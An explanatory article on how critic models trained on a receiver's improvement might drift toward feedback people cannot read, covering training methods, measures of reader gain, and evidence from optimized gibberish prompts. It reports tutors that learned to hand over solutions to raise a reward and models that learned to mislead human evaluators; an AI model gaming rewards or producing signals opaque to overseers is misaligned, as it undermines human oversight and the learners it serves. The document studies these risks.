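# Drift of AI critics' feedback toward signals only the receiving model can use

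## How a critic is trained by another model's improvement

A critic is a language model that reads a task and an attempted answer and writes feedback on the answer. Another model, the receiver, uses the feedback to revise the answer. Researchers now often train critics according to whether the receiver does better after reading their feedback. This method favours advice that works, and nobody has to read the critiques, but it doesn't check whether a person could follow the feedback or learn from it. Training might therefore gradually push a critic toward terse, idiosyncratic or hidden signals that help the receiver and mean little to anybody else. Drift refers to this change. Whether it happens in critics is still an open question. There is little direct evidence, and much of the case for expecting drift comes from other kinds of system.

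### The loop and its two readers

The basic procedure has three steps: an attempt, a critique and a revision. Software users already meet it in products. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, describe a critic inside Google's coding agent Jules that reviews every proposed change to a program before the user gets to see it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the loop a general form. A model receives a prompt and writes an attempt. A source of feedback, which may be a person, a program interpreter or another model, comments on it. The comment then joins the attempt in a longer prompt, from which the model writes its next version. So when a receiver "reads" a critique, the critique has become part of its input text and shifts the probabilities of whatever it writes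 next. (Papers also call the receiver the actor, the generator or the policy.)

A critique's reader may be the model that produced the answer or an overseer, a person who uses the critique to judge the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) sorts earlier research by this distinction. Research on self-correction spends extra computation on critique to get a better final answer, while research on scalable oversight aims to improve the judgment of people supervising models whose output they cannot fully check alone.

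The same critique can help both a person and a model. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a program should open files only inside one directory. The critique points out that the program checks just the beginning of the file's path, so it would also open files in another directory with a name that starts the same way. A programmer can learn from this why the code is unsafe, and a model could use it to repair the code. But the critic's training signal usually comes from only one of them.

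### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and sampling from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities. The model writes several outputs, a reward function gives each a numerical score without an explanation, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Song and colleagues point out that the signal is usually a single bit per attempt, and that a model that never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from.

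For a critic, the output is the critique. A refinement reward is a reward that the training procedure computes from the receiver's revised answer.

Any such reward is a stand-in for what the designers want, and a model can sometimes raise it by means they would not have chosen. The standard restraint uses a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the critic as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training then subtracts a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

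KL = the average, over critiques c that the trained critic writes, of log [ P_trained(c) / P_reference(c) ]

If the trained critic and the reference model assign a phrase the same probability, the logarithm of the ratio is zero. If the trained critic assigns it ten times the probability that the reference model did, the phrase adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the total. Training maximizes the reward minus β times this total, so a larger β penalizes departure from the reference more heavily. The total doesn't directly measure readability, though the two may well be related.

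### CTRL: the receiver's tests as the critic's reward

The plainest use of a refinement reward is CTRL, short for Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning, which Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, built for programming problems. Write x for the problem, y′ for the first program, c for the critique and y for the revised program. The critic Q has adjustable weights θ, and π is the receiver. The score R(y) is 1 if the revised program passes all its unit tests and 0 if it does not. CTRL looks for the weights that maximize

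J(θ) = E [ Σ_c Q_θ(c | x, y′) · Σ_y π(y | x, y′, c) · R(y) ]

where E averages over problems and first attempts. In words: take every critique the critic might write, weighted by how likely the critic is to write it; take every revision the receiver might then produce, weighted in the same way; and average the test results. Xie and colleagues freeze the receiver, so its weights stay the same while the critic learns. They also treat it as a black box, since the method needs only the programs it writes.

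They call this a proxy task because they want helpful critiques but consider helpfulness hard to measure directly. A sandbox, by contrast, can run a program against its tests without any human labels. This measures exactly whether the program passes, but it may miss other things one might want from a critique.

Only a small fraction of possible critiques lead to a working program, so reinforcement learning cannot train the critic from scratch. Xie and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They run the first program and give a model the outcome as a hint. For a partly working program, the hint contains the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The model writes a critique without mentioning the hint, and the critic learns to write such critiques without seeing the hint. The critic also learns to structure each critique as an analysis, suggestions for improvement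 and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

The results separate the two stages neatly. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the receiver alone solved 7.88% of problems. One round of critique and revision raised that to 8.36% with the untrained critic, and to the same 8.36% after supervised training. Reinforcement learning took it to 11.76%. Nearly all of the gain in solved problems came from the stage in which the revision's test result supplies the reward. (The finished critic also helped a receiver it had not trained with, GPT-4o.)

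A small example shows what one update does. In a sample task from Xie and colleagues, a function must check whether every odd index of a list holds an odd number. The attempted program also requires an even number at every even index, so it rejects lists it should accept. Suppose the critic writes the four critiques of this program below, which are invented and much shorter than CTRL's.

| Critique | Score of the revision | Advantage |
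|---|---|---|
| "Test only the odd positions. The program also rejects lists with odd numbers at even positions, which the task allows." | 1 | +1 |
| "Rename the function and add a comment." | 0 | −1 |
| "The loop stops one item too early." | 0 | −1 |
| "nums[1::2]" (Python notation for every second item, starting at index 1) | 1 | +1 |

The last column follows from the group-relative advantage, the device at the centre of an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO:

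A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The scores 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failure gets −1. Training then raises the probability of the first and fourth critiques and lowers that of the other two. If only the first revision had passed, its critique would have received about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the scores would provide no training signal. Xie and colleagues see this as a benefit, because training then concentrates on problems where the quality of the critique makes a difference. In their runs, each group held eight critiques, the training set held 18,820 problems, and the KL coefficient was 0.001. A separate clipping rule limits how far each update can move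 the critic.

GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole critique. Xie and colleagues first tried an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict how well a piece of text will score. The predictions were unstable. They attribute this to the way a critique's quality depends on several interlocking features, which kept the network from learning which parts had led to the reward. GRPO doesn't use such a network, so a stray phrase in a successful critique becomes more likely along with the advice that helped, and only repetition over many groups can separate the two. The scores also depend partly on luck, because the receiver writes only one revision per critique and may fail despite good advice or succeed despite bad advice.

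### Other ways to score a revision

The simplest score is whether the revision is correct. Its obvious flaw is that a critic gets full credit when the attempt was already right and the receiver leaves it alone. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this score with two alternatives on school mathematics problems, again with a frozen receiver.

| Attempt → revision | Correctness | Change in correctness | Weighted correction |
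|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards look different and, for the critic, are nearly the same thing. The change column equals the correctness column minus a number that the attempt fixes in advance, and the critic has no influence over the attempt. Both rewards therefore favour the same critiques. The experiment agrees: both produced conservative critics, which kept right answers from going wrong but did little to repair wrong ones. The weighted reward produced aggressive critics, which repaired more and spoiled more. (In CTRL's formula, which divides by the spread within each group, even the 0.2 would cancel out. The weights matter only in procedures without that division.)

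Xi and colleagues attribute both failures to the critic's uneven judgment. Under all three rewards, it got better at recognizing either correct or incorrect attempts and worse at recognizing the other kind. They therefore first train the critic with a reward for judging the attempt correctly, then combine that reward with one for a correct revision. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly adds a reward for judging attempts when training a critic that helps a model detect sarcasm in posts with images. A critique earns +1 if the revision fixes a wrong label, −1 if it changes a right label to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The critic is also rewarded for using the required layout and for giving high scores to correct attempts and low scores to incorrect ones.

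*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO) for tasks without unit tests, such as conversation and summarization. RCO rewards a critique by the share of resulting revisions that a judge model prefers to the original answer. Each answer gets four critiques, and the receiver writes five revisions from each critique. The judge compares every revision with the original twice, swapping the order to cancel bias toward the first or second position. A win for the revision counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the critique's utility is the average of its ten comparisons. For example, seven wins, two ties and a loss give 0.8. Using five revisions per critique makes the score less subject to chance than in CTRL, which uses one. The judge compares only answers, which Yu and colleagues present as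 an advantage because it removes the need to assess critiques.

RCO also makes the role of the KL penalty easy to see. Its training rule aims at the critic that would be the best compromise between utility and closeness to the reference model, and that critic has a known form:

P_best(c) ∝ P_reference(c) · exp( utility(c) / β )

If the reference model finds two critiques equally likely and their utilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the best critic writes the more useful one about 1.5 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as often when β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets modest differences in the receiver's success strongly affect what the critic writes.

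In all these methods the receiver stands still while the critic learns. (Xu and colleagues do train it afterwards, with the critic frozen in its turn.) Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, object that a critic which suits an early version of a receiver becomes stale as the receiver improves and its mistakes change. Their method, ECHO, uses co-training: critic and receiver update in the same step, so each adapts to the other. The critic's reward depends on the score before revision, s₀, and after it, s₁, both on a scale with a ceiling of 1:

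reward = ln [ (1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η) ]

The small constant η keeps the expression finite when the score reaches its maximum. If η is 0.05, for example, an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05 and one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.41, so the same improvement earns more when the answer is already nearly perfect. All critiques in a group share the same starting score, so it does not affect how they compare, but the expression still widens the gap between good revisions and slightly better ones. Li and colleagues write that they reward the critic for the gain it brings about rather than for "sounding plausible".

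### Critics trained on human ratings

Sounding plausible matters when people score the critiques, as they did in earlier work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model without reinforcement learning to imitate critiques of summaries that people had written. The model also learned to predict whether people would mark a model-written critique as helpful, and the researchers used these predictions to select the better critiques. They measured success by how much the critiques helped human readers. Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that contained a deliberate flaw, assisted labelers found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The researchers also had models revise their answers, but only as a further check on whether the critiques were useful.

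McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT with a reward based on human judgment. Contractors rated critiques of computer code on a scale from 1 to 7, a reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and PPO then trained the critic to score well with the reward model. Critiques are hard to rate without knowing what is wrong with the code, so contractors first inserted subtle bugs and described each one. The same person then compared several critiques of the altered code and, according to OpenAI, could easily tell which had caught the bug.

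Human ratings also have flaws. McAleese and colleagues mention that style sways them and that contractors may struggle to verify obscure claims. Still, a contractor is unlikely to give a high rating to a critique they can't understand, whereas a critique can earn a high refinement reward even if no person can understand it.

The two kinds of signal can favour different critics. Yu and colleagues trained a comparison critic on model-supplied preferences between critiques, then asked people to evaluate 200 cases. People preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained critic's by 48% to 17%, but to the comparison critic's by only 38% to 29.5%. RCO's lead on the resulting revisions hardly shrank, from 49% to 26.5% against the untrained critic to 47.5% to 27% against the comparison critic. Training on preferences between critiques had made the feedback more attractive to people but hardly more useful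 to the receiver. People still preferred the critiques of RCO, the refinement-trained critic, so in this case training for better revisions did not turn human readers away.

### Where the wording enters the reward

A model's revisions can improve even without a critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that a receiver revising its essays and stories with no critique gained 0.97 points on a writing benchmark. With critiques from a critic trained only on the quality of the revision, it gained 2.11. With a critic trained on the paper's own reward, TAIScore, it gained 2.78. To produce this reward, a judge model reads the task, attempt, critique and revision together, and rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the receiver follows it and whether that weakness improves. Unlike most refinement rewards,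 TAIScore has something other than the receiver read the whole critique, though that reader is also a model.

The additions by Xi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues are more limited, since they check a verdict, a numerical score or the layout, but not the explanation. The KL penalty depends on every word, but it is a separate term and measures only distance from the reference model. Song and colleagues similarly observe that, in training the receiver, rewarding its answers over several rounds remains a well-defined objective even if uninformative tokens replace the feedback.

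In CTRL's formula, a critique's wording affects the refinement reward only through what the receiver does with it. The critique c appears in both the critic's probability of writing c and the receiver's probability of producing a given program after c, but the score R depends only on the program. In the worked example, the two-sentence explanation and the bare "nums[1::2]" both led to a program that passed, so both received +1.

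## Readable, informative and useful feedback

Those two critiques earn the same reward, but only the explanation contains a claim, which any programmer can state. A programmer might not work out that the bare "nums[1::2]" picks the items to test.

A critique is readable if a competent person can say what it claims, informative if it helps that person judge or repair the answer, and useful if it improves the receiver's revision. A refinement reward measures only usefulness. This matters because experiments have shown that a critique can be useful without having the other two properties.

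Feedback can be easy to read and still not help much. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had a language model write feedback on biology questions in six styles, and 321 high-school students used it to correct their answers. Students rated feedback with concrete steps and checklists about as easy to understand as a plain explanation, but they corrected significantly fewer answers with the steps and checklists. The plain explanation did best, with 64.2% of first revisions correct.

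A critique can also look good without being useful. Kim and colleagues replaced a small critic with larger ones and kept the receiver the same. A judge model that saw only the task, the answer and the critique rated the larger critics' feedback higher, but the revisions hardly improved on average. When the researchers kept the critique the same and used a larger receiver, the revisions improved substantially. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports a similar result: when each model took a turn as giver and as receiver of feedback, the results varied much more with the receiver than with the giver. A critique's usefulness therefore depends on the receiver as well as the critique, and a critic that trains with one receiver learns what works on that receiver.

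### Reader gain

All this suggests measuring feedback by what a particular reader does with it. Reader gain is the difference that a critic's feedback makes to a reader's score:

gain(reader, critic) = E[ score with the critic's feedback ] − E[ score with no critique ]

Feedback on a program might score 1 if its reader, a model or a person, repairs the program so that it passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, applied the same idea to the explanations that language models give for their own answers. People answered a question, read the model's explanation and answered again. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the majority went from wrong to right after reading about 18% of the explanations and was wrong after reading 35%. For the remaining 47%, the majority was right both times, so it was impossible to tell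 whether the explanation had helped. The correctness of the model's own answer was almost unrelated to whether its explanation helped people.

The drift at issue is a change in two gains over training: the receiver's gain rises while the human's stays flat or falls. Suppose that researchers test a critic before and after reinforcement learning. The receiver and a group of programmers try to repair the same faulty programs, with these invented results:

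| Share of programs repaired | No critique | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 40% | 46% | 58% |
| Programmers | 30% | 42% | 33% |

This critic has drifted by the definition, because the receiver's gain has risen from 6 points to 18 and the programmers' gain has fallen from 12 to 3.

Someone who tested only the trained critic would find gains of 18 and 3, a gap of 15 points, and might blame the training. But imagine a second critic that gave the receiver 16 points and the programmers 1 before training, and gives them 18 and 3 afterwards. It ends with the same gap, yet training helped both readers equally. Those programmers may simply not know the algorithms well enough to act on good advice. The untrained critic therefore has to be the baseline, with the same problems and equally skilled people. (In CTRL, supervised training comes first, so a further measurement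 between the stages would show which of them did the damage.)

Readers who start from different scores also have different amounts of room to improve. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, adjust for this in their work on AI tutors with a formula from education research, which divides a positive gain by the room left above the starting score:

normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

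In the first example, the receiver's normalized gain rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and the programmers' falls from 0.17 to 0.04. Normalizing makes the two readers easier to compare, but it can't reverse the direction of either change, because each reader's divisor stays the same.

A flat human gain is harder to interpret than a falling one. If people can't repair the programs whoever helps them, their gain will be near zero at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the critic from one point in training), and any improvement in the receiver will look like drift. If people benefit from critiques by human experts but not from the trained critic's, lack of skill isn't the whole explanation.

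### Hard cases

The critiques below are invented, and the table supposes that each one helps the receiver.

| Critique | Readable? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| "The counter update isn't atomic." | To a programmer | To a programmer |
| "Line 14." | Barely | Usually, since it narrows the search |
| "This fails on one input in a trillion." (true, but nobody can check it) | Yes | Only if the critic deserves trust |
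| "Try again." | Yes | No |
| The corrected program, without comment | Yes | For this program, perhaps not for the next |
| "vex 7 7 oblong" | No | No |

The definitions need a *competent* person because of jargon. "Atomic" means that no other process can interrupt the update, and a reader can look that up. A critic that learns to use the proper term may therefore lose beginners without drifting toward a private language. The trial's designers have to decide in advance who counts as competent, which isn't easy. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors with real Python experience, who took a median of 50 minutes per task, sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required.

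The bare line number is terse, but that shouldn't count against it, because a programmer with the code open can look at line 14. A terse critique has lost something only if people can do less with it, which reader gain measures directly.

When nobody can check a critic's diagnosis, even a true one, a person can only accept or ignore it. Accepting it raises the person's score whenever the critic is right, so an average over mostly correct critiques can't distinguish blind trust from understanding. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked factual claims with an AI assistant's help, and it separates the cases in which the assistant was right from those in which it was wrong. Showing people only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right and didn't significantly lower it when the assistant was wrong. Some other forms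 of help were the most beneficial when the assistant was right but the most harmful when it was wrong, and brought no overall improvement. A measurement of human gain should therefore include wrong critiques and report their results separately.

Asking a model to try again can improve its answer even when the request contains no information about that answer. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained a small critic to help GPT-3, whose weights stayed fixed, with tasks such as putting words in alphabetical order. GPT-3's first attempts were exactly right 63.7% of the time. This rose to 66.1% with the trained critic's feedback and to 65.9% with the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." The critic's gain was therefore 2.4 points over the first attempt, but only 0.2 over a second attempt with the fixed sentence. Reference critiques brought GPT-3 to 75.9%, so the task did leave room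 for better feedback. "No critique" in the formula therefore has to mean a second attempt without feedback, because otherwise the critic gets credit for the extra attempt.

Even a control instruction with no specific feedback needs careful wording. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a generic control that begins "Your solution contains errors." In a trial with both right and wrong answers, that sentence would reveal which answers were wrong if only those answers received it. Uncertainty about whether a critique caused an improvement also makes it harder to select critiques for training. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) notes that a correct revision may follow a vague or irrelevant critique that did not contribute to it, and adds a separate check of the critique's relevance.

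Gibberish that works is the simplest case. If "vex 7 7 oblong" reliably makes the receiver fix a loop, the receiver's gain is high and the person's is about zero. Reader gain would also register a fluent critique that helps the receiver and misleads people, which an automatic measure of fluency would miss. (The steganographic gap, a measure used for hidden messages, rests on a similar comparison between readers.)

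### Answer handover

Answer handover, where the critic supplies the answer instead of explaining the error, is a harder test of the definitions. If the critic returns a corrected program without comment, both the receiving model and a person can copy it. Both gains rise, so comparing them shows no drift, even if the person has learned nothing about what was wrong.

Experiments with AI tutors show how strongly a reward of this kind can encourage handover. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on conversations with a simulated student, a second language model with fixed weights. The reward was the student's success on the mathematics problem from the conversation, which it could still see. Before training, the tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 11.3 percentage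 points. After training on the student's success alone, these figures were 89.5% and 36.2 points. Adding a penalty for conversations that judge models rejected could bring handover down to 10.6%, but the student's improvement then shrank to 25.3 points. Most critics write a single message rather than hold a conversation, but their incentive is much the same.

Macina and colleagues tried to remove the tutor's incentive to hand over the solution by changing the test. Their student attempts a variant of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and sees only its own side of the conversation. A copied answer doesn't solve the variant, but without an explicit rule against handover, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the rule. The student's normalized gain was nearly the same (0.23 without the rule and 0.25 with it). The student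 did about equally well whether it worked out the method or copied it into its own notes, so training didn't discourage handover. The comparison rests on one run of each version, at the smallest model size.

A person's improved revision is similarly weak evidence that a critique taught them anything. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 354 economics students. It compared feedback that teaching assistants wrote alone with feedback they wrote after seeing an AI system's suggestions. Students who received the AI-assisted feedback wrote better revised essays, by half a standard deviation, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a later test of what they had learned. A stricter test of a critique would be to take it away and give the person a new program with the same kind of error. For a related purpose, Joshi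 and colleagues wrote new questions that rephrased the original, reversed its answer or required similar reasoning. Their readers could still see the explanation, however, so the test showed whether they could apply it rather than whether they remembered it.

Researchers often filter out feedback that hands over the answer. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) masks any passage that reveals the correct answer, and *Recovering Reliable Supervision* describes a filter that drops a criticism if it contains the reference answer and the student's solution does not. But a critique can give the answer away without stating it. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) gives the example of a remark that Mexico produces a lot of coffee, which lets a reader pick "mexico" from a list of options without reading the question. Furuhashi and colleagues told their model not to reveal answers, but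 29 of its 222 pieces of feedback still pointed to the right option, and they left those out of their analysis. In a study of drift, leaving out such feedback could hide the effect, because a critic that increasingly hands over answers would lose more of its critiques at the later checkpoint. It would be better to keep and label these critiques, and to report the results with and without them.

### A trial with human readers

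A trial that could detect drift would start from a fixed set of answers, so that only the critiques change between checkpoints. It would assign people at random to five kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What it shows |
|---|---|
| None, with a second attempt | What people can do alone |
| The trained critic's critique of a different answer | The effect of its style without relevant content |
| The untrained critic's critique | The starting point |
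| The trained critic's critique | The effect of training |
| An expert's critique | Whether people can benefit from feedback on these problems |

The receiver would get exactly the same texts. When Kim and colleagues ran the mismatched control on a model, the model improved less than it did with no critique.

Some participants would repair faulty programs. Others would grade a mix of faulty and correct ones, since a critic that finds fault with everything would otherwise look good. Readability could be tested separately by having participants restate the critique's claim before they act on it and having someone else check the restatement against the critique. The time people take also matters. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), people who checked a system's answers took a median of 322 seconds without an explanation and about 36 seconds less with the fullest explanation.

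Earlier trials offer practical lessons for testing with people. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran a month-long pilot in which people saw solutions from successive rounds of training in order. The researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. In the main experiment, they mixed solutions from different rounds at random, gave people 45 seconds per solution and capped each person's work at four hours. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed each person a question only once and did not say which model had written the output.

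The trial would take a lot of people's time, though not a prohibitive amount. Detecting the hypothetical fall from 42% to 33% with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level would require about 450 repairs per condition, and more if the same people contribute many of them. At ten minutes per repair, that is 75 hours per condition and 375 hours for all five, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' study.

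No published study appears to have run such a trial on critiques. Kirchner and colleagues came closest when they trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. People judged its solutions from before training and from two later checkpoints. The judges' accuracy and speed fell noticeably, and late in training the solutions became largely unintelligible. This is direct evidence that a reward for correct results can make text harder for people to use. But the text was the model's own working, whereas a critique has to be usable by another model, which might keep it closer to ordinary language.

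Wen and colleagues also compared outputs before and after training, and found that people's error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, while the programs hardly became more correct. However, the reward imitated human evaluation, so the model had an incentive to persuade people, whereas critics trained on a receiver's revisions do not.

Studies of critiques have left out either the second checkpoint or the human reader. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques raised the share of model answers in which people noticed a flaw from 54% to 78%, but didn't track that benefit over training. Kim and colleagues' human raters compared finished responses, not critiques. Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, did follow feedback through training. They trained a model to write comments that helped a simulated student revise economics essays, and had GPT-4 rate the comments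 for teaching quality. At the best setting, the average rating rose from 63.1 before this training to 72.4 after three rounds. The score for encouraging students to find improvements themselves rose from 67.8 to 79.2, the opposite of what happened with the mathematics tutors. This counts against the idea that such training must make feedback worse for people, but the evidence is limited because GPT-4 also graded the revised essays that determined which comments the training favoured.

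## The argument that refinement reward permits drift

The argument that a refinement reward may let a critic drift away from ordinary language has five premises:

1. The reward depends only on the receiver's revision.
2. Many critiques, some of them unreadable, lead to equally good revisions.
3. Some unreadable critiques lead to better revisions than readable ones do.
4. Training can get from ordinary language to the unreadable critiques.
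5. Nothing else in training holds the critic to ordinary language.

The argument covers two kinds of drift. Passive drift, which doesn't depend on premise 3, would happen among critiques that earn the same reward, because the critic's wording could become less readable without lowering its reward. Driven drift, which doesn't depend on premise 2, would happen if unreadable critiques earned more reward, because training would then push the critic toward them. A light restraint may be enough to prevent passive drift, but a restraint on driven drift has to outweigh the extra reward.

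Most of the evidence comes from optimized prompts rather than from critics. An optimized prompt is text that a search procedure picks because a model does well after reading it. This resembles training a critic with a frozen receiver, because the model reading the text stays fixed and the text is judged only by that model's output. But a prompt usually stays the same for a whole task, whereas a critique has to tell the receiver something about one particular answer.

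### The receiver is also a reader

In CTRL, premise 1 holds by construction, since the unit tests run only the revised program. A sceptic can still object that the receiver must interpret the critique, and that it learned language from human-written text. If critiques that people can't understand were also useless to the receiver, the reward alone would keep critiques readable. Akyürek and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that receivers respond best to natural language.

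The objection is reasonable, but it rests on a matter of fact: whether a model can use only what a person can understand. Where those two abilities coincide, a refinement reward favours readable critiques. Where they come apart, the reward follows the receiver. (Rewards that depend on a model's opinion of the critique itself, such as Kim and colleagues' TAIScore, fall outside the argument.)

### Different texts, the same result

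Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prompts have evil twins* that one of the two abilities can exist without the other. They had the model Vicuna-7B write 100 outputs from an ordinary prompt, then searched for a different string that would make those outputs as probable as possible. The search replaced one token at a time, using the model's gradients to find promising replacements. They compared two prompts by measuring the KL divergence between the distributions of outputs that the model writes after each, which is zero if the model behaves identically.

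For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4 saw the same 100 outputs and proposed a readable prompt, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. The garbled string therefore imitated the original prompt much more closely.

A later paper, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), suggests that models process such strings differently from ordinary text but reach nearly the same predictions. It studied optimized prompts for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. The prompts used rarer tokens than ordinary text, and a simple classifier could distinguish the two with high accuracy from a small part of the model's internal activity. In instruction-tuned models, predictions for the two kinds of prompt were similar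 in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. A reward that depends only on the output can't reflect the difference in the middle layers.

Many different strings can also produce the same output from a model. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) collected 208 ten-token strings, each of which made a model write the same continuation as an ordinary passage. They deleted the tokens that had no effect, then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average was about 300 substitutes, but half of the tokens had 15 or fewer.

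The same study also gives good reasons not to call these strings unreadable. The last token is often intelligible and leads naturally into the output. Other tokens are keywords loosely related to the output's subject, and much of the rest is filler. The four researchers' judgments about which tokens seemed important were informative, since the tokens they marked had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others.

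But they made those judgments with the model's output in front of them. An overseer needs to know what a critique means before the receiver acts on it, and picking out the influential words isn't enough. The word "stars", for example, reveals the subject of the garbled prompt but not the request. Still, the finding suggests that a drifted critic is more likely to produce broken language with recognizable keywords than a cipher.

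Another objection to premise 2 is that exact ties are rare. A single revision scores 0 or 1, but training aims to raise the receiver's chance of success, so ideal training would distinguish a critique that gives the receiver a 50% chance from one that gives it 51%. Real training often can't. The receiver would have to write about 20,000 revisions after each critique for that difference to be twice its standard error, whereas Xie and colleagues draw 16 critiques of each attempt over the whole of CTRL's training. Small differences between individual critiques therefore behave like ties. Training can more easily detect the effect of a habit of wording that recurs across thousands of problems, because the evidence for or against the habit adds up.

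This argument doesn't establish which kind of critique training will favor when readable and unreadable ones earn the same reward. Unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones, but the critic won't necessarily drift toward them, because training samples from the critic, which starts out writing ordinary language. Suppose that a readable critique has a probability of 9% and an unreadable one 1%, that both always succeed, and that every other critique fails. In the simplest model of policy learning, where each critique has its own adjustable score, an average update raises a successful critique's score in proportion to its current probability. The readable critique's score then rises nine times as fast, so its lead grows.

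*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the tendency to collapse onto a few outcomes to maximizing expected reward. Early in a critic's training, this tendency should favor ordinary language. It could also preserve odd phrases that appear by chance in several early successes, because each such phrase gains probability and then has more chances to succeed. Under GRPO, this can happen only in groups with mixed results. Passive drift therefore seems more likely to add quirks to the feedback than to turn it into gibberish.

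### Unreadable text that works better

Driven drift requires more than imitation. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest parallel to a critic's training, a system that learned to write prompts by reinforcement learning. The system consisted of a small trainable network added to a frozen language model. It was rewarded for prompts that improved the output of a second frozen model, which was treated as a black box. Five-token prompts gave this second model an average accuracy of 75.8% over seven text-classification datasets, compared with 68.6% for human-written prompts. Many of the best prompts were gibberish. One prompt learned for rewriting reviews with the opposite sentiment was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

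Deng and colleagues then restricted the system to fluent prompts. The prompts' perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, fell from about 254,000 to 82. But a score for how well the rewritten reviews kept their content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4, and overall performance dropped. Some loss was to be expected, because the best prompt in a restricted set can't beat the best prompt in the full set, but this loss was large. The fluent prompts also weren't necessarily informative. One was "I love my life (", from which a person would learn nothing about the task.

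These models were weak by current standards, and gibberish may have compensated for their inability to follow instructions. Rakotonirina and colleagues similarly say that models now handle natural-language prompts well enough to make garbled ones largely unnecessary for ordinary tasks. More recent work suggests that gibberish can still help. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) deleted tokens from clear prompts, most of which consisted of worked examples, and kept the deletions that improved results. The shortened prompts looked incoherent but matched or beat those from leading prompt-optimization methods on several tasks, including with instruction-tuned models.

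One of their examples is much milder. With a well-known instruction to work step by step, the model InstructGPT had an accuracy of 81.5% on arithmetic word problems. Accuracy rose to 86.7% when the instruction lost several words and became "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". The new version is ungrammatical, but anybody can still follow it. A critic that drifted this far would be less fluent but almost as useful to people.

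The evidence differs when the text has to carry specific information. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took short passages and searched for noisy strings that two models could translate back into the originals. They then asked models ordinary questions about the content. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search.

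| Form of the passage | Simple factual questions | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 98% | 88% |
| Noisy string from the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

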